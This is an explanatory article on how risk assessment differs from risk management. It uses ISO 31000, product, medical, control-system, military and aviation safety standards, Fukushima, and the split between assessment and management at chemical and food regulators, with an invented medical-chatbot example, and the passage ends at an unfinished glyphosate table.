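# Risk management and risk assessment in AI governance and safety engineering: how they differ and why it matters

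## What is the difference between assessing a risk and managing it?

Risk assessment means finding out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, then comparing the result with a limit. Risk management is the continuing process in which an organisation sets that limit, assesses the risk, acts on the result, decides whether to go ahead and monitors what happens afterwards. Assessment is only one stage of this process, so an organisation can assess a risk well without reducing it.

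Engineers, public health agencies and financial firms used the terms "risk assessment" and "risk management" long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. Both are now common in AI governance, the laws, standards and company policies that aim to keep AI systems from doing harm. The difference matters in practice because testing a new model for dangerous abilities only produces information. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on who reads the results, what limit they compare them with, and what they must do if the model exceeds it.

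### The basic terms

Much of the general vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, sets out a process that any organisation can follow. The companion document, *Risk Management* (2022), lists definitions.

Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. For example, a user who is having a heart attack comes to harm if they stay at home because a medical chatbot suggested indigestion. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the chatbot's tendency to overlook urgent cases. Risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is. The hazard already exists before launch, when the chatbot is still on its developer's server, but it poses no risk to patients because none are relying on it.

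Risk criteria are limits, fixed in advance, that an organisation uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Each limit may be a number, a band on a scale from low to high, or a requirement from a law or standard.

Risk assessment consists of three activities. Risk identification is finding and describing what could cause harm, and how. For example, someone recognizes that the chatbot might mistake a heart attack for indigestion, and that the user might then not call an ambulance. Risk analysis is estimating how likely and how severe that harm is. Risk evaluation is comparing the estimate with the risk criteria. It is easily confused with "model evaluation", which in AI means testing what a model can do or tends to do. Such a test usually provides evidence for risk identification or analysis. It becomes part of a risk evaluation only when someone uses the result to estimate a risk and compares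 that estimate with a limit.

Risk treatment is action that changes a risk, such as having a nurse check the chatbot's conversations. Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. ISO notes that it can include unidentified risk, so a figure for residual risk covers only the harms that someone looked for.

### Harm or objectives

Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, following ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014). ISO 31000 defines it more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what an organisation expected, including a welcome one, so the definition covers a product that sells far better than planned as well as one that injures people.

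How risk is defined can change what counts as dealing with it. ISO lists sharing the risk, for example by buying insurance, as one treatment. If the chatbot's operator insures itself against lawsuits, it protects its own finances and so reduces the effect of uncertainty on its objectives. But just as many patients are harmed as before, so under the harm-based definition the operator has not treated the risk.

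ISO narrows this gap by advising organisations to consider their obligations and the views of stakeholders, who include anyone a decision can affect, when they set criteria. Its 2022 vocabulary also ties an organisation's objectives to stakeholders' needs and expectations. But the organisation still decides how much weight to give stakeholders. When a danger falls mostly on outsiders, as many dangers from AI would, the harm-based definition is the better guide, because an organisation can't satisfy it by shifting harm onto other people.

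### The process in ISO 31000

Before it examines any particular risk, an organisation that follows ISO 31000 defines the scope of the work by deciding which activity to cover, over what period, with what exclusions, and which decisions the work should inform. It considers external factors, such as the law and the expectations of outsiders, and also how it operates, which can itself be a source of risk. Then it sets its risk criteria, which establish how it will measure likelihood and consequences, how it will account for combinations of risks, and how much risk it is willing to take.

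ISO says those criteria should reflect the organisation's values, resources and obligations. This matters for the distinction between assessing and managing risk because evaluation needs a limit that analysis cannot supply. Testing can show how often a chatbot misses a heart attack, but somebody has to decide how many misses are too many. ISO places that decision before the assessment, though it advises organisations to keep the criteria under review and amend them if necessary.

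Assessment comes next. NSW Government's *Risk Management Process*, guidance for public agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, divides it into identification, analysis and evaluation. In identification, officials ask what can happen and why. In analysis, they ask what the consequences would be, how likely they are, which measures already limit them, how reliable those measures are, and what happens if they fail. In evaluation, they ask whether the current level of risk is acceptable against the criteria.

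ISO advises organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the sources, which for an AI developer would include what users do with a model after release. Analysis may be numerical, descriptive or both. ISO acknowledges that very uncertain events are hard to quantify, especially when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques. It also advises analysts to record their assumptions and the limits of their methods, and to pass these on to decision-makers, who need to know, for example, whether an estimate of "six a month" rests on a year of hospital records or on a guess.

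Evaluation is the step where assessing a risk is easily confused with deciding what to do about it. ISO's vocabulary defines evaluation as a comparison that helps with the decision about treatment. The process standard lists what the comparison may lead to, which includes doing nothing more, considering treatment, analysing further, keeping existing safeguards or rethinking the objective. NSW Government describes evaluation itself as deciding whether to treat, accept, avoid or share the risk. ISO's narrower usage is more helpful because it separates the comparison from the decision. Once a limit exists, anybody with the estimate can see whether it exceeds the limit, but choosing what to do takes authority, money and often a willingness to delay a product. One committee may do both in the same meeting, but an organisation can also make the comparison and never decide how to respond.

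Treatment is itself iterative. The organisation chooses an option, plans it, carries it out, checks whether it worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and takes further action if it isn't. Treatment therefore includes assessment, because the organisation has to estimate the remaining risk before judging it. Besides sharing a risk, the organisation can remove its source, make the harm less likely or less severe, make an informed decision to keep the risk, or avoid it by not starting the activity or by stopping it. A treatment plan should give the reasons for the choice, the people responsible, the resources, the performance measures and the dates. ISO warns that even a carefully designed treatment may not work as expected and may introduce new risks.

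The list of treatments also includes taking on more risk to pursue an opportunity, so managing a risk does not always mean making things safer. ISO 31000 is a set of guidelines and sets no limit of its own on risk. If no treatment is good enough, it advises organisations to record the risk and keep it under review, but does not tell them to stop. An organisation could therefore follow every step and knowingly keep a large risk. It would at least have a record that somebody made that decision and why, and others could challenge it.

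After treating a risk, the organisation continues to monitor and review it. ISO defines monitoring as continual checking for change from the performance that the organisation requires or expects. It can apply to the risk, a safeguard, or the whole management process. Review means checking whether these are still suitable and effective. The NSW Government says the process should restart after events such as a reorganisation, a new project, updated data, a major outside inquiry, or a change in the law. It also tells agencies to learn from near misses as well as actual losses.

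Two activities run alongside all the others. The first is communication and consultation, which brings in different kinds of expertise and the views of those affected, including when the organisation sets its criteria and evaluates the results. The second is recording and reporting, which documents what the organisation found and did. ISO describes the process as iterative in practice, although people usually draw it as a sequence. The organisation returns to identification when it discovers a new hazard and to analysis when a safeguard stops working. It may have to revisit its criteria when the law changes.

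In ISO's scheme, assessment is one stage of the risk management loop, though chemical and food regulators treat assessment as separate from management. ISO marked the 2018 edition for revision in October 2024 and sent its members a committee draft of a third edition in January 2026. According to ISO's timetable, the comment period closed on 1 March. The 2018 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one.

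### A worked example

In this invented example, a company runs a medical advice chatbot that holds 200,000 conversations a month. Before looking at the chatbot's record, the company sets a limit of one serious harm a month, on average, from the chatbot's mistakes.

The company's analysts identify a way harm could occur. A user describes an urgent condition, the chatbot fails to recognise it, and the user puts off treatment. The analysts then estimate that 2% of the 200,000 monthly conversations concern something urgent (4,000), that the chatbot misses 3% of those (120), and that 5% of the misses end in serious harm (6). The risk therefore exceeds the limit of one case a month.

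That comparison completes the assessment. Suppose the company files the report and does nothing else. The analysts found the right hazard, did the arithmetic correctly and reached the right verdict, but even a more precise estimate would not have protected any patients. The chatbot still causes about six serious harms a month, or 72 a year, when the limit is 12 a year.

Suppose instead that the company goes on to treat the risk. It hires nurses to go through the conversations and call back users whose symptoms look worrying. The nurses catch 80% of the misses, leaving 24 of the original 120, and 5% of 24 is 1.2 serious harms a month. This is still over the limit, so the company treats the risk again. It narrows the permitted uses of the chatbot, sending people with certain kinds of complaint straight to a telephone line. That halves the remaining harms to 0.6 a month. The residual risk is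 now within the limit, and the company decides to keep the service running.

Some months later, monitoring shows that the share of urgent cases among the chatbot's conversations has doubled, perhaps because a local clinic has closed. If everything else has stayed the same, the expected number of serious harms has also doubled, to 1.2 a month, and the risk is over the limit again even though the chatbot and the nurses are performing as well as before. The company has to go back to analysis and then, most likely, to treatment. Raising the nurses' catch rate from 80% to 90% would halve the misses that get past them and bring the expected number of harms back to 0.6 a month.

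| Stage | What happens | Serious harms expected per month |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | The company fixes its limit | Limit: 1 |
| Identification and analysis | 200,000 × 2% × 3% × 5% | 6 |
| Evaluation | 6 is above 1; **assessment ends here** | 6 |
| First treatment | Nurses catch 80% of misses | 1.2 |
| Second treatment | Narrower uses halve the remainder | 0.6 |
| Monitoring | The share of urgent cases doubles | 1.2 |
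| Return to assessment | 1.2 is above 1 | 1.2 |

This simple calculation leaves out several things that a real company would have to deal with, including uncertainty. Suppose the true miss rate could be anywhere from half to twice the estimated 3%. Before treatment, the range is 3 to 12 harms a month, all of it above the limit, so even a rough estimate is enough to show that the company has to act. After treatment, the range is 0.3 to 1.2, which includes the limit, so the company needs a better estimate to show that it has done enough.

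Serious harms are too rare for a simple count to be much use in monitoring. If they occur independently, then at an average of 1.2 a month, about three months in ten will pass without any. At an average of 0.6, about one month in eight will bring two or more. A company that watched only the count of injured patients could feel reassured when the risk was too high and alarmed when it was acceptable. The share of urgent conversations is a far better signal, because the company can measure it across thousands of cases. The misses that the nurses catch are also useful, because these near misses show how often the chatbot is failing. The company would have to find out separately how many misses the nurses overlook, for example by having a doctor review a sample.

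The treatments may have side effects that need monitoring. If users come to expect a call from a nurse, some may wait for it when they should go to hospital, and then more than 5% of the remaining misses would end in serious harm. The estimate of 0.6 also covers only the one chain of events that the analysts described. In the first month, 196,000 of the 200,000 conversations were not urgent. The chatbot may have recommended a dangerous dose of a common drug in some of them, and the estimate does not include that risk.

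Finally, the company could get back within its limit by raising it, which would be cheaper than adding nurses. If the limit were two harms a month, the new figure of 1.2 would pass with no extra staff. ISO's advice to review criteria leaves room for this, and there can be honest reasons for it, such as evidence that patients would fare worse without the chatbot. But if the company raises the limit whenever an estimate exceeds it, the limit no longer constrains the risk. An outsider would want to see the order of events and the company's stated reasons in the record.

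### Six functions to look for

The words in a document's title are a poor guide to what the document covers. ISO itself notes that people also call treatment mitigation, elimination, prevention or reduction. In chemical engineering, AIChE's *Risk assessment*, an entry in the process safety glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, applies the term to using the results of a risk analysis to make decisions, a good part of which ISO would place after assessment. It is safer to ignore the labels and look for the work itself. Six functions are enough to tell whether a law, a standard, a company policy or a test report deals with assessment alone or with management as a whole:

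1. Setting criteria. Look for a statement of how much risk is too much, with a date earlier than the results. "We will keep risk low" does not qualify, because no finding could ever contradict it.
2. Identifying. Look for a description of who could come to harm and by what route. A bare list of topics, such as "medical misinformation", names a worry and leaves out the route.
3. Analysing. Look for an estimate of both likelihood and severity, in numbers or in words, with the reasons behind it. A model's score on a test is evidence for an estimate; it doesn't yet amount to one.
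4. Evaluating. Look for the place where somebody holds the estimate against the criteria and states the result. Many pages of findings can go by without this sentence.
5. Treating. Look for an action, a person responsible for it, and a fresh estimate of the risk that remains. Not launching the system, or withdrawing it, should be among the options.
6. Monitoring. Look for what the organisation will measure after its decision, how often, and which reading would make it start again.

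## How do safety engineering standards draw the line?

Safety engineers broadly agree that assessing a risk means estimating it and comparing the estimate with a limit. Their standards differ on who sets the limit, whether anyone must formally accept the remaining risk, and what to call the whole process. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the structure varies even among standards devoted to risk management. Some standards use "risk management" to mean the entire process, aviation uses it for one of four components, and the most general safety guide doesn't define it.

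### Assess, reduce, assess again

That general guide is *Safety aspects*, known as Guide 51, the source of the harm-based definition of risk. ISO/IEC wrote it for committees that draft standards for products as different as lifts and medical devices. It defines risk assessment as risk analysis plus risk evaluation. In Guide 51, analysis includes identifying hazards, which ISO 31000 lists as a separate step of assessment, so assessment covers the same work in both documents.

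Safety engineering standards call any measure that lowers a risk "risk reduction" and place it outside risk assessment. Risk reduction is narrower than "treatment" in ISO 31000 because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, it excludes transferring or accepting a risk.

A manufacturer alternates between assessing risks and reducing them. The manufacturer works out who will use the product, including children and others who may not understand its dangers, and how they might predictably misuse it. The manufacturer then identifies the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal, and estimates and evaluates each risk. If a risk isn't tolerable, the manufacturer reduces it and repeats the assessment.

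The guide does not define risk management, and the phrase appears only in the bibliography, in the titles of other standards. The guide still covers much of the work of risk management, including setting limits, choosing safeguards and checking that they are effective. It has much less on who in a company has the authority to decide, or on what the company must monitor after a sale. Its wording is also inconsistent in places. For example, the foreword describes the 2014 edition as strengthening risk reduction "in the overall risk assessment process", although the definitions put reduction outside assessment.

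ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. In principle, a manufacturer therefore has less freedom than an organisation setting its own criteria under ISO 31000. But somebody still has to interpret those values, and the guide allows them to consider cost-effectiveness too. The guide also does not specify who assesses the risk. A committee can assess known hazards once and write the result into a product standard, or it can tell each manufacturer to do its own assessment. A company that follows a detailed product standard may therefore be relying on an assessment that others made years earlier.

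For risk reduction the guide sets an order of priority:

1. Inherently safe design, which removes the hazard or reduces the risk by changing the product itself.
2. Guards and protective devices.
3. Information for users, such as warnings and instructions.

The designer of a metal press, for example, would first try to reduce the force so that it couldn't crush a hand. If the job needed the full force, the designer would add a guard and make the machine stop when someone opens the guard, and would use a warning label only for any remaining danger. Designers follow this order because a safe design tends to stay safe, whereas guards can fail or people can bypass them, and users may not read the instructions. A manufacturer can't substitute a label for a guard that it could reasonably have fitted.

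### Medical devices: judging the total

ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971, defines risk management as the systematic application of policies, procedures and practices to analysing, evaluating, controlling and monitoring risk. Analysing and evaluating risk together make up risk assessment. ISO confirmed the standard in March 2025, so this definition is still current.

Manufacturers must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but ISO doesn't specify the levels. Manufacturers also write a risk management plan and keep records of the process in a risk management file. For any hazard, an inspector should be able to trace the file from the analysis to the safeguard, the evidence that it works, and the judgement about the remaining risk. This makes it harder for a company to complete an assessment and then forget about it, because an inspector can see when a hazard has no recorded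 decision.

After dealing with the risks individually, the manufacturer has to judge the device's overall residual risk. Suppose an infusion pump can cause a serious injury in 50 separate ways, each with a probability of one in 100,000 per use. The manufacturer might accept each of these risks but not their total, which is about one injury in 2,000 uses. The plan must state in advance how the manufacturer will judge the total, and ISO allows the criteria for it to differ from those for individual risks.

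After production, the manufacturer must still collect information about the device in use, review it for relevance to safety and act where necessary. The standard does not cover a doctor's decision to use the device on a particular patient. That decision involves weighing the residual risk against the expected benefit, and sometimes only a clinician who knows the patient can make it.

### Control systems: from estimate to design target

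IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant. Its 2010 edition divides the work into a "safety lifecycle" of 16 phases. Hazard and risk analysis is phase 3, after the concept and the scope. Most of the later phases cover specifying, building, installing, validating, operating and modifying the system, and the last is decommissioning.

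The analysis produces a target for the designers. Suppose a storage tank would overfill once in ten years without protection, and the company can tolerate one overfill in 5,000 years. An automatic cut-off must then fail at most once in every 500 times the tank needs it. The standard groups such targets into four "safety integrity levels". One failure in 500 falls into level 2, which runs from one in 100 to one in 1,000. The level determines how rigorously the engineers must design and test the cut-off. If they later modify the system, they must analyse the effect on safety and return to the appropriate phase of the lifecycle.

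IEC 61508 also uses the term "functional safety assessment" for a check on whether the finished work has achieved the required safety. The assessors must have some independence from the project, and more demanding safety levels require more independence. In ISO 31000's vocabulary, this check is closer to review than to risk assessment.

### Weapons systems: who accepts the risk

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, divides the work into eight elements:

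1. Document the approach to system safety.
2. Identify and document hazards.
3. Assess and document risk.
4. Identify and document ways of mitigating it.
5. Reduce the risk.
6. Verify, validate and document the reduction.
7. Accept the risk and document the acceptance.
8. Manage risk for the rest of the system's life.

Assessment has a narrow meaning here. Analysts give each possible accident one of four severity categories and a probability level, then use a matrix to rate the risk as high, serious, medium or low. An accident is "catastrophic" if, among other criteria, it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million. A catastrophic accident is rated a serious risk if it is "remote" (unlikely but possible) and a medium risk if it is "improbable" (generally less than a one-in-a-million chance).

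The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The risk level determines who that authority is, and the matrix sets no limit above which a risk is forbidden. Under the department's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), the program manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to an official at program executive officer level, and high risks go to the component acquisition executive, a senior procurement official. A representative of the system's users must also agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Acceptance must come before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard.

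This arrangement makes it hard for a risk to continue just because nobody made a decision about it. But it depends on the judgement of officials who also want the system delivered, and a program manager can accept an improbable risk of death without approval from anyone more senior.

A risk acceptance covers only a particular configuration, use and environment. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference presentation on the new rules, explained that the 2012 edition dropped the term "residual risk" because officials must accept the risk as it stands at each test or deployment, whether or not all the planned safeguards are ready. If a fielded system turns out to be riskier than they thought, they need a new acceptance to keep using it. The alternative is to ground the fleet, which Gill said was generally unacceptable to the forces for operational reasons. She advised officials in that position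 to introduce warnings, procedures, training and protective equipment immediately, and to set a period for funding and fitting a proper remedy.

Those immediate measures are the weakest kind, and the Department of Defense ranks them last, after eliminating the hazard, altering the design, adding engineered safety features and installing warning devices. Analysts are not allowed to record a hazard as eliminated on the basis of these measures, however thorough the training.

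### Aviation: monitoring has a different name

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety management rules for governments and for companies such as airlines. ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026) divides a government's safety programme into four components: policy, objectives and resources; safety risk management; safety assurance; and safety promotion. Safety risk management covers identifying hazards, assessing the risks, and accepting, mitigating, avoiding or transferring them. Safety assurance includes monitoring performance, managing change and checking whether earlier actions worked.

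US rules for airlines and other aviation companies make the same division. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Management Systems* (2025) puts risk assessment and control under safety risk management, and performance monitoring under safety assurance. "Risk management" here covers only part of the process, so a reader who took it to mean the whole would wrongly conclude that the rules omit monitoring. The two components are connected, because under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability* (2015), a company must apply safety risk management again whenever its assurance work finds a new hazard or an ineffective control.

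The latest international amendment, which became applicable on 26 November 2026, strengthens this feedback. Governments must now have a process for evaluating whether their actions on safety risks were effective, which ICAO had previously only recommended. They no longer have to establish an "acceptable level of safety performance", a criterion they had difficulty setting, according to ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025). Instead, they need indicators for measuring safety, with numerical targets only where appropriate.

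The table compares the five approaches.

| Standard | Inside assessment | Outside assessment | Name for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Identifying hazards, estimating risk, comparing it with the tolerable level | Risk reduction and its validation | None defined |
| ISO 14971 | The same steps, using the manufacturer's criteria | Control, overall residual risk, review, post-production duties | Risk management |
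| IEC 61508 | Hazard and risk analysis, phase 3 of 16 | Safety requirements, design, validation, operation, modification | Safety lifecycle |
| MIL-STD-882E | Assigning severity and probability | Hazard identification, mitigation, verification, formal acceptance, tracking | System safety process |
| ICAO Annex 19 | Assessing the risks of identified hazards | Action, under "safety risk management"; monitoring, under "safety assurance" | Safety management |

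### Limits in numbers

None of these process standards sets a single numerical limit on acceptable risk, but regulators in some industries do. For large passenger aircraft, US and European guidance says that a catastrophic failure condition (one that would typically destroy the aircraft and kill most people on board) should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour.

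The guidance also explains where the number came from. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Roughly a tenth of those resulted from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million flight-hours. The regulators then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them.

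A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours. Over that time, one failure condition exactly at the limit would cause an expected 0.09 accidents, and 100 such conditions would cause an expected nine.

No manufacturer can confirm such a figure by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of components and how the components depend on each other. The regulators also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is.

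Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation judges risk against an upper and a lower level. For someone living near a nuclear site, the upper level is a one in 10,000 chance per year of being killed by an accident there, and the lower is one in a million. The regulator expects the risk from new facilities to be no higher than the upper level. Inspectors don't normally press for further improvement once a risk is below the lower level, but the operator still has a legal duty to reduce risk.

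Between the two, the operator must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. An employer may leave a risk in place only if the cost, time and trouble of reducing it would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a new valve costs £300,000 and would prevent harm worth £200,000. The valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the operator would probably have to fit it, because £300,000 isn't grossly disproportionate to £200,000.

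ALARP makes it harder to separate risk evaluation from risk treatment. With a fixed limit, an analyst can judge a risk by comparing the estimate with the limit. With ALARP, the analyst also needs to know what else the operator could do to reduce the risk and what it would cost. The judgment can change even if the risk doesn't, because a safeguard that was too expensive ten years ago may be cheap now. ISO/IEC likewise advise reviewing the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable.

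### Leveson's objection to probability estimates

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks probability estimates mislead people about complex systems. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents in such systems come from inadequate control over how the parts interact, and often happen even when every part works as specified.

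One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that the legs generated a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was a known effect. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both behaved as specified, so adding up component failure rates would not have revealed the danger.

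She also objects to multiplying probabilities as if failures were independent. At the Bhopal pesticide plant in India in 1984, several safety systems were out of service or inadequate when toxic gas escaped. An analyst who treated those failures as independent would have calculated a tiny probability of them all happening at once. But they had common causes, including cost-cutting and poor maintenance. Management decisions like these have no failure rate, so analysts tend to leave them out and underestimate the risk.

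Her alternative starts with the constraints that a system must never violate, such as "the engines must not shut off before landing". Analysts then examine how software, operators, managers and regulators enforce each constraint, and how that control could fail. The method produces requirements for the design and the organisation, but no estimate of likelihood to compare with a limit. It therefore skips much of what the standards call assessment and goes almost directly from identifying hazards to controlling them.

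George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer then also at MIT, answered similar criticism in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He argued that a good probabilistic analysis examines thousands of scenarios involving multiple failures, so engineers are more likely to notice complex interactions. He said it also makes them state their uncertainty and gives different specialists a shared picture of the system. He agreed that the methods dealt poorly with software failures, design errors, safety culture and human mistakes during an accident. He therefore wanted the numbers to inform decisions but never be their only basis.

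Some evidence supports his view. In 1975 the *Reactor Safety Study*, a probabilistic analysis for the US nuclear regulator, found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that designers had focused on. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor malfunction, became a small leak through a stuck valve, and got worse because the operators misread what was happening.

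Leveson's objection is strongest for software, and the Department of Defense accepts much of it there. Under its standard, an assessment of software can't rely solely on severity and probability, because engineers can't use historical data to estimate the probability that a software function will fail. They look instead at how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. If software acts autonomously and an error could be catastrophic, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. If they skip any of this, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The program manager must then choose between paying for the missing work and preparing a case for someone to accept a high risk. Rating the risk as high until the work is done seems the right default when nobody can produce a credible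 probability.

### An estimate that nobody acted on: Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut most of its electrical power. Three reactors melted down. The government's Investigation Committee found in its interim report of December 2011 that the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had obtained an estimate of such a wave almost three years before the disaster.

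In 2002 TEPCO estimated the highest likely tsunami at 5.7 metres. In 2008 it tried assuming, based on a government body's view, that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast, and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The ground around reactors 1 to 4, which include the three that melted down, was about 10 metres above the sea. The 2011 tsunami reached roughly 14 to 15 metres.

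TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption behind the new estimate of a 15.7-metre wave. In July 2008 they decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method, and they didn't build defences against a wave that high while they waited. The company gave the estimate to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

Asking for more analysis was a legitimate response to an uncertain estimate, and ISO 31000 lists it among the options. Japanese courts later acquitted the executives of criminal negligence, partly because the judges did not think the estimate was reliable enough to require shutting the plant down. But TEPCO had other options. According to the committee, TEPCO's staff thought a sea wall would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen, so a wall begun in 2008 would not have been ready in time. Watertight doors and backup power on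 higher ground would have been much quicker to install, and TEPCO could have justified them as a precaution while the engineers kept studying the wave.

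## Why do chemical and food regulators keep assessment apart from management?

Chemical and food regulators treat risk assessment as separate from risk management, not as one stage of it. Scientists assess the risk, and public officials then combine the assessment with evidence about costs and practicality to decide what to do. Regulators separate the two to keep officials from bending the science to fit a decision they have already made, and to keep scientists from making political choices they were not appointed to make.

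Chemical and food regulators use "risk assessment" more narrowly than ISO does. Their assessments end with an estimate of the risk and its uncertainty, and officials then judge whether the risk is acceptable.

### Why Congress asked for the Red Book

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gave the standard account of this division in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually known as the Red Book.

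In the 1970s Congress passed many laws on toxic substances, while chemists learned to detect suspect chemicals at ever lower concentrations. Regulators knew little about most of these chemicals. Researchers had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans, though about 1,500 had reportedly caused it in animals. They had tested only about 7,000 of more than five million known substances.

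Agencies had to extrapolate from rats to people and from high doses to low ones, and both industry and public-interest groups attacked their methods. Decisions on asbestos, formaldehyde and saccharin were especially controversial, and Congress passed a special law to keep saccharin on the market. Some critics suspected that the agencies' policy preferences were distorting their science. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, wanted a scientific panel outside the agencies to assess the risks.

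Congress asked for a study of three proposals: separating the scientific work from regulatory decisions, having one organisation assess risks for every agency, and giving all the agencies the same guidelines. The council appointed 14 people from universities, industry, government and a trade union to a committee that worked from October 1981 to January 1983.

### Four steps, then a choice

The committee divided risk assessment into four steps:

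1. Hazard identification: finding out whether a chemical can cause a particular health effect.
2. Dose-response assessment: estimating how the probability of that effect changes with the dose.
3. Exposure assessment: estimating how many people take in the chemical, how much and for how long.
4. Risk characterization: combining the previous two steps to estimate how much harm will occur, and describing the uncertainty.

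Suppose a solvent has leaked into a city's water supply. It causes liver tumours in rats, so toxicologists treat it as a cancer hazard for people. They estimate that each microgram a person drinks daily over a lifetime adds a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. Two million residents drink an average of five micrograms a day. Multiplying these figures gives ten extra cancers over the residents' lifetimes, and the assessment ends there.

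Deciding whether ten cancers are too many is part of risk management, which the committee defined as evaluating alternative regulatory actions and selecting among them. Officials might compare installing filters, finding another source of water and doing nothing. They would consider engineering, economic, social and political information as well as the estimate of ten cancers. The committee said this choice necessarily involves value judgements about whether a risk is acceptable and whether the cost of controlling it is reasonable.

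Assessors don't always complete all four steps. Under a 1958 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to ban any food additive found to cause cancer, so nobody needed to estimate doses or exposures. In other cases, assessors have to repeat some of their work after officials draw up the options. For example, if a filter would remove 80% of the solvent, the assessors would recalculate the exposure and report two extra cancers instead of ten.

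### Distinct tasks in the same organisation

The committee's first recommendation was that agencies maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and considering how to manage them. If economic or political concerns affected the science, or merely seemed to, people could lose confidence in the assessment and the decision could lose legitimacy.

But the committee advised against moving assessment to an organisation outside the regulatory agencies. It had examined four agencies that organised the work differently and found that no structure had a clear advantage. In the early 1970s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted assessments from a separate research institute, but from 1976 one of its own directorates both assessed risks and drafted the options for managing them. At the FDA's Bureau of Foods, assessors and the people who wrote regulations worked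 in different offices.

The committee found no benefit from separation, but it could easily have missed one. The agencies had different laws, staff and histories, and there were no accepted criteria for comparing them. The committee also acknowledged that it relied heavily on its members' own experience.

The committee had better arguments about the drawbacks of separate organisations. Assessors need to know which options officials are considering, and officials need to ask assessors how far they can trust an estimate. Where the two groups worked in different organisations, the committee saw delays and conflicting priorities. It also pointed out that assessors would have to make some policy choices wherever they worked, so a new organisation would have to become politically accountable for those choices.

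Instead, the committee wanted agencies to write down each assessment in full, including the reasons for their assumptions, before deciding whether to regulate. Independent scientists would review the assessment before the agency announced its plans, because an agency has, in practice, already decided whether to act by the time it announces them. The committee also proposed common guidelines for all the agencies, which a permanent board would keep up to date.

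Even a good assessment would not end the disputes. A panel of government scientists had jointly assessed formaldehyde, and the scientific community accepted the result, but the agencies still did not regulate it in the same way. The committee saw nothing wrong with that, since agencies may have different legal duties and deal with different levels of exposure.

Some regulators later separated assessment from management more strictly than the committee had recommended. D. Warner North, a committee member, suggested in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that health agencies had arguably gone too far. He stressed that the committee had advocated a distinction between the two and had wanted assessors and officials to keep talking to each other.

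### Food standards and EU law

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two United Nations agencies run jointly, sets international food standards. Its *Definitions for the Purposes of the Codex Alimentarius* use "risk analysis" to mean the whole process of risk assessment, risk management and risk communication. Risk communication means exchanging information and opinions with everyone concerned, including consumers and industry. In ISO's vocabulary, by contrast, risk analysis is just one step of risk assessment.

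The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003) call for a "functional separation" of assessment and management, meaning that different people do the two jobs. International panels of experts assess the risks, and the commission and its committees manage them. The managers give the experts a clear mandate and may ask how different options would change the risk. The experts must report their assumptions, uncertainties and any minority opinions, but the managers are responsible for judging how the uncertainty should affect the decision. Codex also includes monitoring and review in management, so its definition is closer than the Red Book's to ISO's continuing process.

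The European Union went further and gave the two jobs to different institutions. Its General Food Law of 2002 adopted the same three-part scheme and created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), after the "mad cow disease" crisis had damaged public trust in food regulation. EFSA assesses risks and publishes its opinions. The European Commission, usually together with representatives of the member states, decides what to do.

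EFSA cannot ban or approve anything. The law requires the Commission to take EFSA's opinions into account along with other legitimate factors, such as economic, ethical and environmental concerns and whether a rule is practical to enforce. If an assessment finds possible harm but the science remains uncertain, the Commission can take provisional precautionary measures.

### Three bodies and one weedkiller

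Glyphosate is one of the world's most widely used weedkillers. Between 2015 and 2023, three bodies answered three different questions about it.

| Body | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
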